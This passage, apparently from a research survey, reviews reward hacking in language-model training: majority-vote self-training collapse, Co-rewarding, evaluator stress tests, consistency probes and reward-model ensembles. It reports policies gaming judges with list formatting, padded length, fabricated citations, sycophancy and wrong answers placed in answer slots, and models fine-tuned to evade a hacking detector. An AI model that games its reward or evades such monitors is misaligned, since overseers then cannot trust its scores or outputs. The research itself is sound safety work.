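R² = ε × (m_e² / m_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here ρ_e is the error coherence. If ρ_e is zero, R shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, no matter how many labels are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, R instead approaches a floor of ε × (m_e/m_g) × √(ρ_e/ρ_g).

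Suppose 30% of problems have wrong labels, errors and true gradients have the same length, ρ_g is 0.02, and there is no shrinkage. If the errors are incoherent, the angle between the update and the true-label update is about 13° for a batch of 256 and 4° for a batch of 2,560. If the error coherence is 0.1, the angles are 33° and 34°, so the larger batch doesn't help.

Corollary 1 covers errors that are completely random. If each reward of 0 or 1 flips independently with probability ε, a reward r becomes on average

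(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = (1 − 2ε)r + ε

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant ε, so the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the true-label update. If 30% of rewards are flipped, the expected update points in the same direction but is only 40% as long. The same argument would apply to a monitor that made random mistakes.

### Tests of error coherence

To test this, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every rollout. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from identical rollouts. Two true-label updates from separate halves of a batch had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84, because most of each gradient is specific to its problem. The researchers therefore estimated the cosine that would remain with an unlimited number of problems. For majority voting it was between 0.997 and 1.013 on five models from two families. (Sampling error can push this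 estimate above 1.)

The majority-vote errors had almost no shared direction. On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, their mean pairwise cosine was 0.0004 on problems where the majority answer was correct and 0.0002 on the others, about the same as for a random reward. For true-label gradients, the figures were 0.022 and 0.0066.

A wrong label also has little influence on its own problem. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that problem. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 of the problems used in the comparison. The researchers estimate that the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

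The most informative tests corrupt the true labels on purpose. All the results below use the same rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Reward | Share of rollouts with a wrong reward | Estimated cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 9.8% | 1.003 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Flips by a shared rule | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
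| Flips by a shared rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Agreement with one randomly chosen rollout | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | not defined | 0.982 |
| Response length | not defined | −0.415 |

The shared rule flips the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, so the errors favor short responses on every problem. When the rule flips 20% of the rewards, the update points 73° away from the correct one, whereas random flips at the same rate don't change its direction.

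Error coherence alone does not predict the size of the turn. The reward model's errors were slightly more aligned across problems than the shared rule's, yet its cosine was 0.982. This is consistent with Proposition 2, in which misdirection also depends on the size of the errors.

The result for majority voting also depends on which problems are counted. The main comparison leaves out problems where every rollout earns the same true reward, because true labels produce no update there. On Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 problems. The reported counts imply that nearly all of these went unsolved in every rollout, and majority voting can still reward a wrong answer on them. When Wilson and colleagues included the excluded problems, R rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The useful part of the update grew too, so by their figures the angle widened only from about 22° to 28°.

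### What the short runs leave open

Accurate individual updates do not guarantee a good result after many steps. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps with majority-vote labels and again with true labels, using the same 256 problems at each step. At step 20, the majority-vote update still contained 98% of the true-label update and pointed 14° away from it.

The run also improved answers on problems outside the training set. Of 66 hard test problems where the base model's majority answer was wrong, 13 (20%) had a correct majority answer by step 20, compared with 7% from resampling alone. A theory that treats each problem separately cannot explain this improvement.

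Training on true labels still improved accuracy more than training on majority votes. On the MATH-500 test set, the accuracy of single answers rose by 26 percentage points with true labels and 24 with majority votes. The gap was much wider for a vote among 64 answers, where accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels but only to 77.2% with majority votes. The policy trained on majority votes had mostly learned to give in one attempt the answers that its vote already gave before training. Doubling the batch size did not close the gap, so noise from a limited batch is an unlikely cause.

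Errors may instead build up from step to step. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had a mean cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-label gradients. The accumulated error over T steps grew roughly as T^0.594. The exponent would have been 0.540 for errors with random signs, and it was 0.762 for true-label gradients.

The error thus accumulated slightly faster than it would by chance, but more slowly than the useful signal. If those rates held indefinitely, the error would keep shrinking relative to the signal and the policy would not collapse. Since other majority-vote runs do collapse, their errors probably become more coherent later.

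There are early signs of such a change. During the majority-vote run, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy widened from 0.09 to 0.15, while it stayed at about 0.10 when training used true labels. The policy's outputs also became sharply more random after step 15, a period the researchers do not analyze. Their run covered about 6,700 problems in 52 parameter updates, whereas the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues made at least 400 updates before its accuracy peaked.

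### A shared direction that grows

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models how a collapse could develop. The model has N problems, each with two possible answers, plus and minus. The policy's log-odds of answering plus on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv

The parameter u_i affects only that problem. The parameter v affects all of them, as a general preference for one answer would, and λ sets the strength of that effect. If p is the probability of plus and three samples vote, the average push on the log-odds is

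F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so voting strengthens whatever the policy already prefers. With a step size of η, the average change in z_i per training step is

(η/N) × F(z_i) + η × λ² × (average of F over all problems)

The first term shrinks as N grows, because each problem comes up less often, but the second term does not shrink, because every problem moves the shared parameter.

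Suppose the policy leans toward plus with a probability of 62% on half the problems, and equally toward minus on the other half. Their pushes of +0.058 and −0.058 on the shared parameter cancel, so it doesn't move. If chance then raises all the log-odds by 0.1, the plus side pushes with 0.067 and the minus side with only 0.047. The difference moves the shared parameter further toward plus, which widens the imbalance. If the policy had started out 88% confident, the same shift would have produced pushes of 0.076 and 0.084, and the imbalance would have shrunk. The change from widening to shrinking happens at a confidence of 79%.

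The outcome depends on which happens first. Either the individual problems pass 79% confidence, which takes longer when there are more of them, or the imbalance becomes large enough to change their answers. This gives a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F* / F₀))

where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, F₀ is the push at the starting confidence, and F* is the push at 79%. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, the critical number was about 536. Above it, the agreement reward went to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the level of guessing. The resemblance to the threshold that He and colleagues found is not independent evidence, since other values of λ moved the critical number anywhere from 60 to 5,750.

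Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network that picks which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. A version that cancels any shift affecting all inputs equally never collapsed. When Ding added a shared shift back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough shift nearly every run collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared shift causes collapse in that network.

The model is worse at predicting which runs will collapse. Simulations based on measurements of the untrained networks gave the right outcome in 71% of cases, which is no better than always predicting collapse. In one setup where the theory predicted that the imbalance would not grow, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

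A bonus for giving each answer half the time stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but the network then learned another arbitrary rule, and accuracy still fell to chance. A developer who checks only for repeated final answers could miss this kind of collapse.

### Whether the two accounts agree

Both accounts hold that errors matter most when they push many problems in the same direction. Early in training, pushes toward different answers cancel in Ding's balanced state, much as the errors did in Wilson and colleagues' measurements. A model with low error coherence early in training can still collapse later, because low coherence shows that the errors cancel at that moment, but not whether a small imbalance is growing.

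The main difference is that Proposition 2 takes the labels as given, while Ding's model includes the policy's effect on its own labels. Two experiments suggest that this effect matters. Shafayat and colleagues stored the base model's majority votes and trained against those fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy, although some of those labels were wrong. Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 70% of the true labels with the model's own most common wrong answers, also fixed in advance, and Qwen models still improved in math and science. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem earns little reward when the labels are fixed and differ from problem to problem.

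One measurement seems to favor labels from the current policy. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, votes from the frozen base model were right almost as often as votes from the current policy (33% against 35%). But the frozen model's votes produced only 63% of the update that true labels would have given, compared with 98% for current votes. Fixed labels make each step less useful, but they also remove the incentive to converge on a single answer, an effect that measuring one update cannot capture.

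The accounts conflict over repeated problems. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to accumulate when the policy repeatedly sees the same problems, and they recommend fresh, varied ones. In Ding's model, a larger supply of problems keeps the policy uncertain for longer, which gives the shared direction more time to grow. The evidence so far favors Ding's model on this point. The 32-problem runs of He and colleagues stayed stable through 600 passes. The DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues peaked after at most 9,600 of its 17,398 problems, so its decline began before it had completed one pass.

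In Ding's model, adding problems is not always dangerous, because training on one problem can also make the policy more confident in its different answers to others, and this can outweigh the shared push. That might help explain why models with strong mathematical training last longer. Rahman and colleagues found that only the math-specialized Qwen model in their comparison improved under majority voting, but a Llama model also improved after they trained it further on mathematical text and worked solutions. Higher initial confidence would also explain this pattern, so these results do not separate the two causes.

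The accounts most plausibly describe successive stages. At first, wrong votes are mostly specific to their problems and cancel out, so accuracy rises. But a small shared component persists and grows until it changes the majority on one problem after another. Measuring error coherence at intervals throughout a run that collapses would test this directly, but neither paper does so.

### Stopping before the collapse

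A small held-out test can detect when accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO with true labels and stopped training when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that step.

They also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, and accuracy held up through three passes. Choosing the problems with the strongest initial agreement worked and required no labels. This fits Ding's prediction that a confident policy resists a shared push. The policy may also have had little left to learn, since the agreement reward quickly approached 1 and settled around 0.9.

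A high agreement reward is also a poor warning sign, since it appeared both in these stable runs and in the collapsed ones. KL divergence was more informative because it stayed far lower on the easy problems than in the run that collapsed. Researchers have since proposed other safeguards, including agreement across rephrased questions. But according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), agreement still doesn't independently guarantee that an answer is correct.

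## Consistency across rephrased and related questions

A wrong answer can win a majority vote among rollouts for a single question. A stricter check requires the model to give the same answer when the question is reworded, or to give logically consistent answers to related questions. The usefulness of this check depends on how many wrong answers also pass it.

### Labels from a rephrased question

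In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained policies on agreement between two versions of the same math problem. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, first rewrites each problem with a new setting and wording but the same answer. The policy then writes eight answers to each version, and the most common answer to each version becomes the label for the other.

Suppose a model answers a question and its rewritten version eight times each. On the original, five answers are 12 and three are 15. On the rewrite, six are 15 and two are 12. Plain majority voting would reward 12 on the original and 15 on the rewrite, which reinforces both mistakes. Co-rewarding rewards 15 on the original and 12 on the rewrite, so it doesn't reinforce either mistake on the version where that mistake is already the most common answer.

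Rewarding consistent answers across rephrased questions helps with mistakes that depend on wording. It does not penalize the collapse seen in majority-vote training, where a policy gives the same answer to every problem, because that answer also matches across rephrasings and earns the full reward. At most, rephrasing makes this collapse harder to reach.

The results fit that limit. On 7,500 MATH problems, plain majority voting collapsed, but training with rephrased questions stayed stable. On about 14,000 DAPO problems, both collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the MATH rewrites differed more from their originals. An AI grader's scores for sentence complexity changed by 9% between the original and rewritten questions on MATH, and by 4% on DAPO. This explanation is still a guess, because it rests on only two datasets, which also differ in difficulty.

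### Labels from a slower teacher

A second variant of Co-rewarding leaves the questions alone and takes the labels from a teacher, a copy of the policy that changes more slowly. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average:

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × policy

The weight α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the run. The teacher writes eight answers to each question, and its majority answer is the label. If the policy suddenly switches to a new answer, that answer gets no reward until the teacher switches to it too. A third variant combines the teacher with rephrased questions.

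The table gives average accuracy on four math tests (MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME 2024), calculated from the scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Model and training problems | True labels | Majority vote | Rephrased questions | Slow teacher | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 60.3 | 58.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 58.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 56.2 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 39.7 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.8 |
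| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 65.0 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 60.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO | 40.7 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 39.0 | 38.9 |

On DAPO, the slow teacher beat majority voting by 3 to 11 points. Rephrasing alone helped less, and it slightly hurt the largest model. True labels still worked better than every alternative there.

The majority-vote score for Qwen3-4B on DAPO comes from before that run collapsed. Afterwards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 2.8%, down from 73.4%. Its accuracy on CRUX, a test of reasoning about code, barely moved (53.0% before, 52.8% after), so a developer who watched only that test would have missed the collapse. Zhang and colleagues think the model had learned to put a wrong result in the place reserved for a math answer, which did little harm to its reasoning elsewhere.

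### Where the stability comes from

The experimenters also tested a teacher frozen at the starting model. For Qwen3-4B on DAPO, the accuracy of its labels stayed at around 25%, whereas with plain majority voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell to almost zero. Separating the labels from the current policy is therefore enough to prevent the collapse, as Shafayat and colleagues also found with stored votes. But the labels improve only if the teacher is updated. For Qwen3-8B on DAPO, the average score was 58.5 with a frozen teacher and 61.3 with an updated one.

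The corresponding test for rephrasing trained a policy on both versions of every question, with each version using its own majority vote. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 59.8 on MATH, compared with 58.6 for voting on the original questions alone and 60.3 for exchanged labels. Having more questions accounted for about two thirds of the gain for Qwen3-8B and a little over half for Llama. Zhang and colleagues credit the exchange of labels with keeping training stable, but the exchange accounts for less than half of the improvement in test scores.

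The teacher's stability may also be partly due to the length of the runs. The DAPO runs lasted 300 to 330 steps, and the teacher changes more slowly as training goes on. The last 100 steps replace less than a tenth of its parameters with the policy's, so by then it is nearly frozen. If a policy drifted slowly enough toward a shared wrong answer, a teacher that kept following it would drift too, and these experiments do not show how long that would take.

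Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, tested Co-rewarding again on DAPO problems and found smaller benefits. These are their averages over eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering many subjects:

| Model | True labels | Majority vote | Rephrased questions | Slow teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 46.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 29.3 |

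Du and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune Co-rewarding well. But the two teams' measurements also differed before any training, when Qwen3-8B scored 27.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, in the first study and 88.3% in the second. A gap that large probably comes from differences in how the teams prompted the model and read its answers. Part of the improvement in the first study may therefore come from the model learning the expected answer format.

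The rival method disturbs the model instead of the question. It copies the policy, takes one training step that makes the copy's most confident word choices less likely, and samples answers from both. If an answer has a share p₀ of the normal samples and p₁ of the disturbed ones, its score is

2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

and the answer with the highest score becomes the label. An answer with 60% of the normal samples but 5% of the disturbed ones scores 0.09 and loses to one with 30% and 20%, which scores 0.24. This avoids rewrites that accidentally change a question's meaning, which Du and colleagues describe as a frequent and serious problem. Their method had the best average of the label-free methods on all three models, but on Qwen3-8B it led majority voting by only 0.7 points.

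### Perturbing the answer instead of the question

The same idea can test a score from an LLM judge. If a summary scores well because of its bullet points and headings, the score should fall when someone removes them and keeps the content. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, built a check on this principle. For each output, the Evaluator Stress Test produces five versions with a different format and the same content, and five with different wording and the same format. It then compares the average drops in the judge's score:

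G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

If changing the format lowers an output's score by 0.3 and changing the wording lowers it by 0.1, G is 0.75. An output with a G above 0.6 counts as a suspected exploit. The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

G can fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that the paper gives for it. In one of the paper's examples, rewording raises the score by 0.12 while reformatting lowers it by 0.31, which makes G about 1.6. The "content drop" also measures sensitivity to phrasing more than to the quality of the content, because the reworded versions must keep the original meaning.

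Akter and colleagues trained Llama models against fixed judges and collected human labels for 1,200 outputs. Their abstract reports a precision (the share of flags that were correct) of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. These figures match the results for summaries scored by GPT-4. Across all tasks and judges, precision was 71.7% and recall was 75.2%.

These results also come from combining the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks whether the judge still agrees with human raters, and the other tracks whether correct answers rest on invalid reasoning. Without the stress test, precision was 68.1% and recall was 70.8%, so the stress test added about four points to each.

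The paper also reports higher figures for games and simulated robots, 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports the same figures from six detectors, none of which perturbs outputs, so they do not support the stress test.

A more revealing experiment used exploits that don't depend on format. The stress test alone caught 76% of format-dependent exploits, but only 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of cases where the model simply agreed with the user, and 18% of invented citations, because these three kinds of output keep their undeserved scores in every format. The detector that compares the judge with human raters caught about 70% of the format-independent exploits, but it needs human ratings of current outputs, which makes it much closer to a held-out test than to a consistency check.

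The evidence on training pressure is limited. In one experiment, Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models that had a description of the detector and instructions to evade it. The detector's recall fell from 78.6% to 68.7%, and its false positive rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. The paper describes no reward for passing the detector, so the experiment does not test what a policy would learn by optimizing against the detector.

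A second experiment used the detectors during training. When they flagged more than 10% of a sample, the training program intervened, for example by cutting the judge's scores for flagged outputs by 20%. Human raters preferred the trained model's output in 60.4% of comparisons, up from 52.1%, a real improvement on a measure outside the reward. But the paper does not report recall after this training. A format penalty does not reduce the reward for a fabricated citation, so the remaining exploits could be mostly ones that the stress test misses.

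### Why consistent answers can still be false

If answers contradict one another, at least one of them is wrong, but answers that agree can still be false. Two older lines of work show how much this matters. One trains a probe on a fixed language model and the other evaluates and adjusts forecasts, so neither involves a policy hacking a reward.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what a model represents as true without using any correct answers. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average for each ending, so that the probe cannot simply learn which word came last. The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and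 p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes the easy solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01.

Across five models and ten datasets, these probes were right 71.2% of the time. Reading the answer from the model's own output gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers reduced the output's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but not the probe's. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions.

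Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them. Take a property h that is 1 if a question has more than ten words and 0 otherwise. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

and the second is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe has the lowest possible loss and has learned only the length of the question. The exact opposite of the truth does equally well. For this reason, Burns and colleagues scored each probe in both directions and kept the higher accuracy.

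A second theorem extends this result to probes that are less than certain. Under a slightly corrected loss, for any probe and any choice of classification, there is another probe that produces that classification with exactly the same loss.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words at random to each movie review in a set. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead contained a fictional character's opinion of the review, the probes predicted that opinion. In both cases, they had found the most prominent feature in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) states explicitly that the method assumes truth is the most prominent feature left after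 it removes the difference between "Yes" and "No".

More consistency conditions would rule out some features that pass the check without tracking the truth. A feature that tracks a randomly added word, for example, would break the rule that "A and B" can be true only if A is true. But Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist, because language models can also represent what other people believe, and those beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. Someone who thinks whales are fish will also deny that whales are mammals, and will answer the same way however the question is worded. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt Burns's suggestion that a model might contain only a few such truth-like features, so that people could list them and pick the right one, because representing the views of many groups and individuals helps a model predict internet text.

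Work from 2025 and 2026 extends this argument to training. The collapse of Co-rewarding on DAPO shows that a model rewarded for consistency across wordings can learn to give the same wrong answer to each one. The low recall on fabrications in the stress test shows that exploits of this kind also occur in open-ended writing.

### More consistent forecasts that are no more accurate

Forecasts provide a cleaner test of the difference between measuring consistency and optimizing it, because they can eventually be checked against what happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten checks based on the laws of probability. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both A and B.

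They measured violations by the profit a bettor could guarantee. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both at those odds and make money whoever wins. For an event and its opposite with forecasts p and q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p + q = 1 and about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%. They chose that value as the threshold for failing a check.

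More consistent forecasters were also more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the check. Some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with accuracy across forecasters, while others were only weakly correlated with it. The comparison left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. They used a program to give the model related questions and adjust its forecasts to remove the opportunities for guaranteed profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on the other checks, and did not become more accurate.

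Suppose a model gives an event a 60% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. Changing both to 50% removes the contradiction without adding any information about whether the event will happen. The original correlation between consistency and accuracy came from comparing different forecasters, and a model that understands the world better will tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting the forecasts makes them more consistent without improving that understanding, which is what made consistency a useful sign.

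## Several reward models, second objectives and constraints

Consistency checks compare several answers, or several versions of one answer. A reward model *ensemble* instead compares several models' scores for the same answer. Disagreement among the scores is a warning of possible reward hacking.

### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose k reward models give an answer the scores R₁ to R_k. A training program can turn them into one reward in three common ways:

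mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

variance-penalized score = mean − λ × variance of the scores

The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Three made-up answers show the difference, with λ = 0.5:

| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 from every model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 from every model | 3 | 3 | 3 |

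The top answer exploits one faulty model. The mean still ranks it above the second answer, but the other two formulas rank it below. If the third answer exploits an error that all five models share, all three formulas rank it first.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters, in place of human judgment, to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. All five started from the same pretrained network and saw the same data, but with different random seeds for the final layer and the order of examples. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

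The first experiments used best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles beat the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the large model's score, but selecting by the minimum or the variance-penalized score did not.

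In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum of the reward models' scores or penalizing their variance reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, eliminating the decline required a coefficient of 0.2, which hurt performance substantially.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five reward models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance among them grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. Disagreement was therefore useful as a warning mainly when it did not affect the reward. Low variance did go with better answers here, judging by the large model's scores. Without those scores, low variance could also mean that the policy had found errors common to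 all five models.

### Errors that every model makes

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked for such errors. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary validation data, the models of a given size were almost equally accurate. The researchers then used one model to select the best of n answers and scored its choices with the others. Models from the same pretraining run gave those choices higher scores than models from other runs did.

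Reward models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed tend to make the same mistakes because their internal features mostly come from the same pretraining. The preference data contain few examples of the unusual outputs that optimization favors, so the scores for those outputs depend largely on how the pretrained features extrapolate.

Using several reward models together worked better when they were pretrained separately. With the largest models, summaries of Reddit posts selected by five reward models from different pretraining runs beat the original policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons. The rate was 87.3% for five models from the same run and averaged 85.3% for a single model.

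Combining several reward models did not prevent hacks that all of them rewarded. A policy trained to be helpful came to format roughly 50% of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. When policies were trained to write high-quality summaries, their summaries doubled in length. When they were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims contains fewer errors.

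Coste and colleagues were more optimistic, partly because of how they measured success. The large model that judged the final answers had also produced the training labels. If it scored lists or long answers too highly, answers that exploited this bias would count as better in their results. Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar problem in their own evaluation. A judge trained on the same preference data as the ensemble detected less hacking than a general-purpose language model not trained on those data.

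### What newer work adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that disagreement reveals from those it cannot. Suppose each of J judges reports the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ. Then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1) / J

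Averaging the reward models' scores reduces their independent errors but keeps the errors they share, as adding up gradients does in majority-vote training. As the correlation ρ between the models' errors rises, the models disagree less, which makes the panel look more reliable even though its mean score is less accurate.

A panel of J judges whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent judges. In one audit, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low because the audit used another learned judge in place of true quality, and that judge's random errors look the same as errors shared by the whole panel. However, any systematic mistakes it shares with the panel don't show up in the estimate.

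Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot separate an answer's quality from an error all the judges share. If every judge gives an answer a 3, its quality may be 3, or it may be 1 with a shared error of 2. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or an assumption about the errors.

They also compared ways of combining five judges' scores, using each method to select one of 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. The plain mean chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum and an uncertainty-penalized score, a difference well within chance. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage. The answers also came from a fixed model, and the paper's guarantees do not cover a policy that keeps training against the judges.

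Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained against a panel. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved school math problems, and an evaluator model read each solution. The reward was the log-probability of the evaluator answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the policy itself as evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on true answers. But when training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

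Averaging the scores of four evaluators made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The evaluators were the policy itself and frozen Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models, a more varied group than any in the 2023 experiments. The policy still found formulaic reasoning that most of them scored highly. This result does not show how well using the minimum score or a variance penalty would have worked, since both give more weight to an evaluator whose score is much lower than the others.

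A small amount of ground truth worked much better. Accuracy remained stable when the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, and showing it on 1% prevented most of the decline. One possible reason is that the reward is a log-probability, which has no lower limit. An evaluator that can see the right answer might lower its probability of "Yes" for a wrong solution from 90% to 0.01%, which changes the reward from −0.1 to −9.2. The training method did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a few such prompts could produce very large updates.

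Other recent work tries to avoid the extra computation an ensemble needs. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) use one reward model and ask how much its final layer would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage. If a small change would flip the sign, they give the answer less weight in the update. Their method had the highest win rate in most settings, in comparisons that included a variance-penalized ensemble. But an answer's advantage can have a stable sign and still be wrong if the layers below the last one misrepresent the answer.

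### Fixed weights and adjustable ones

An ensemble contains several estimates of one goal. Designers also combine rewards for different goals, such as passing tests and avoiding flags from a side check. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

total reward = task reward − w × flag

A *constraint* instead sets a limit. Training maximizes the task reward while keeping the average flag rate at or below a ceiling c. In practice, the program still subtracts a penalty, but it adjusts the weight λ as training proceeds:

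λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured flag rate − c))

With a flag rate of 5%, a ceiling of 1% and a step size α of 10, each adjustment raises the weight λ by 0.4. The weight stops rising when the flag rate reaches the ceiling and falls when the rate drops below it. The designer chooses an acceptable flag rate without having to guess the weight that produces it.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe both versions in *IR³*. They compare a trained model with its predecessor to reconstruct the reward that training appears to have optimized, then split that reward into a legitimate part and a part associated with known hacks. One of their repair methods subtracts the hacking part with a fixed weight. Another caps it, typically at 10% to 20% of its original level, and adjusts the weight by the rule above. Hacks that the reconstruction misses do not count toward the cap.

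### Where a component reward stops being useful

Constraints can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 with two rewards to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging other automatic measures of wording and diversity.

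Training on either reward alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. The reward value at the peak is called that reward's *proxy point*. A surface fitted to quality as a function of both rewards peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points.

A made-up formula shows how this can happen. Let x and y be the two rewards, and let

quality = x + y − ½x² − ½y² − ½xy

The last term represents harm from a feature that both rewards encourage, such as excessive length. Quality peaks at x = 1 when y is 0, and at y = 1 when x is 0. But raising both to 1 gives a quality of only 0.5. The best combination is x = y = ⅔, with a quality of 0.67. The best level for each reward is lower when the other is also raised, because both increase the shared feature.

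Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift in their experiment to correlation between the rewards, but they did not vary the correlation directly. They also took the best point from a fitted surface, and no run had reached it. Their stronger evidence is that training toward the joint proxy points gave better results than training toward the separate ones.

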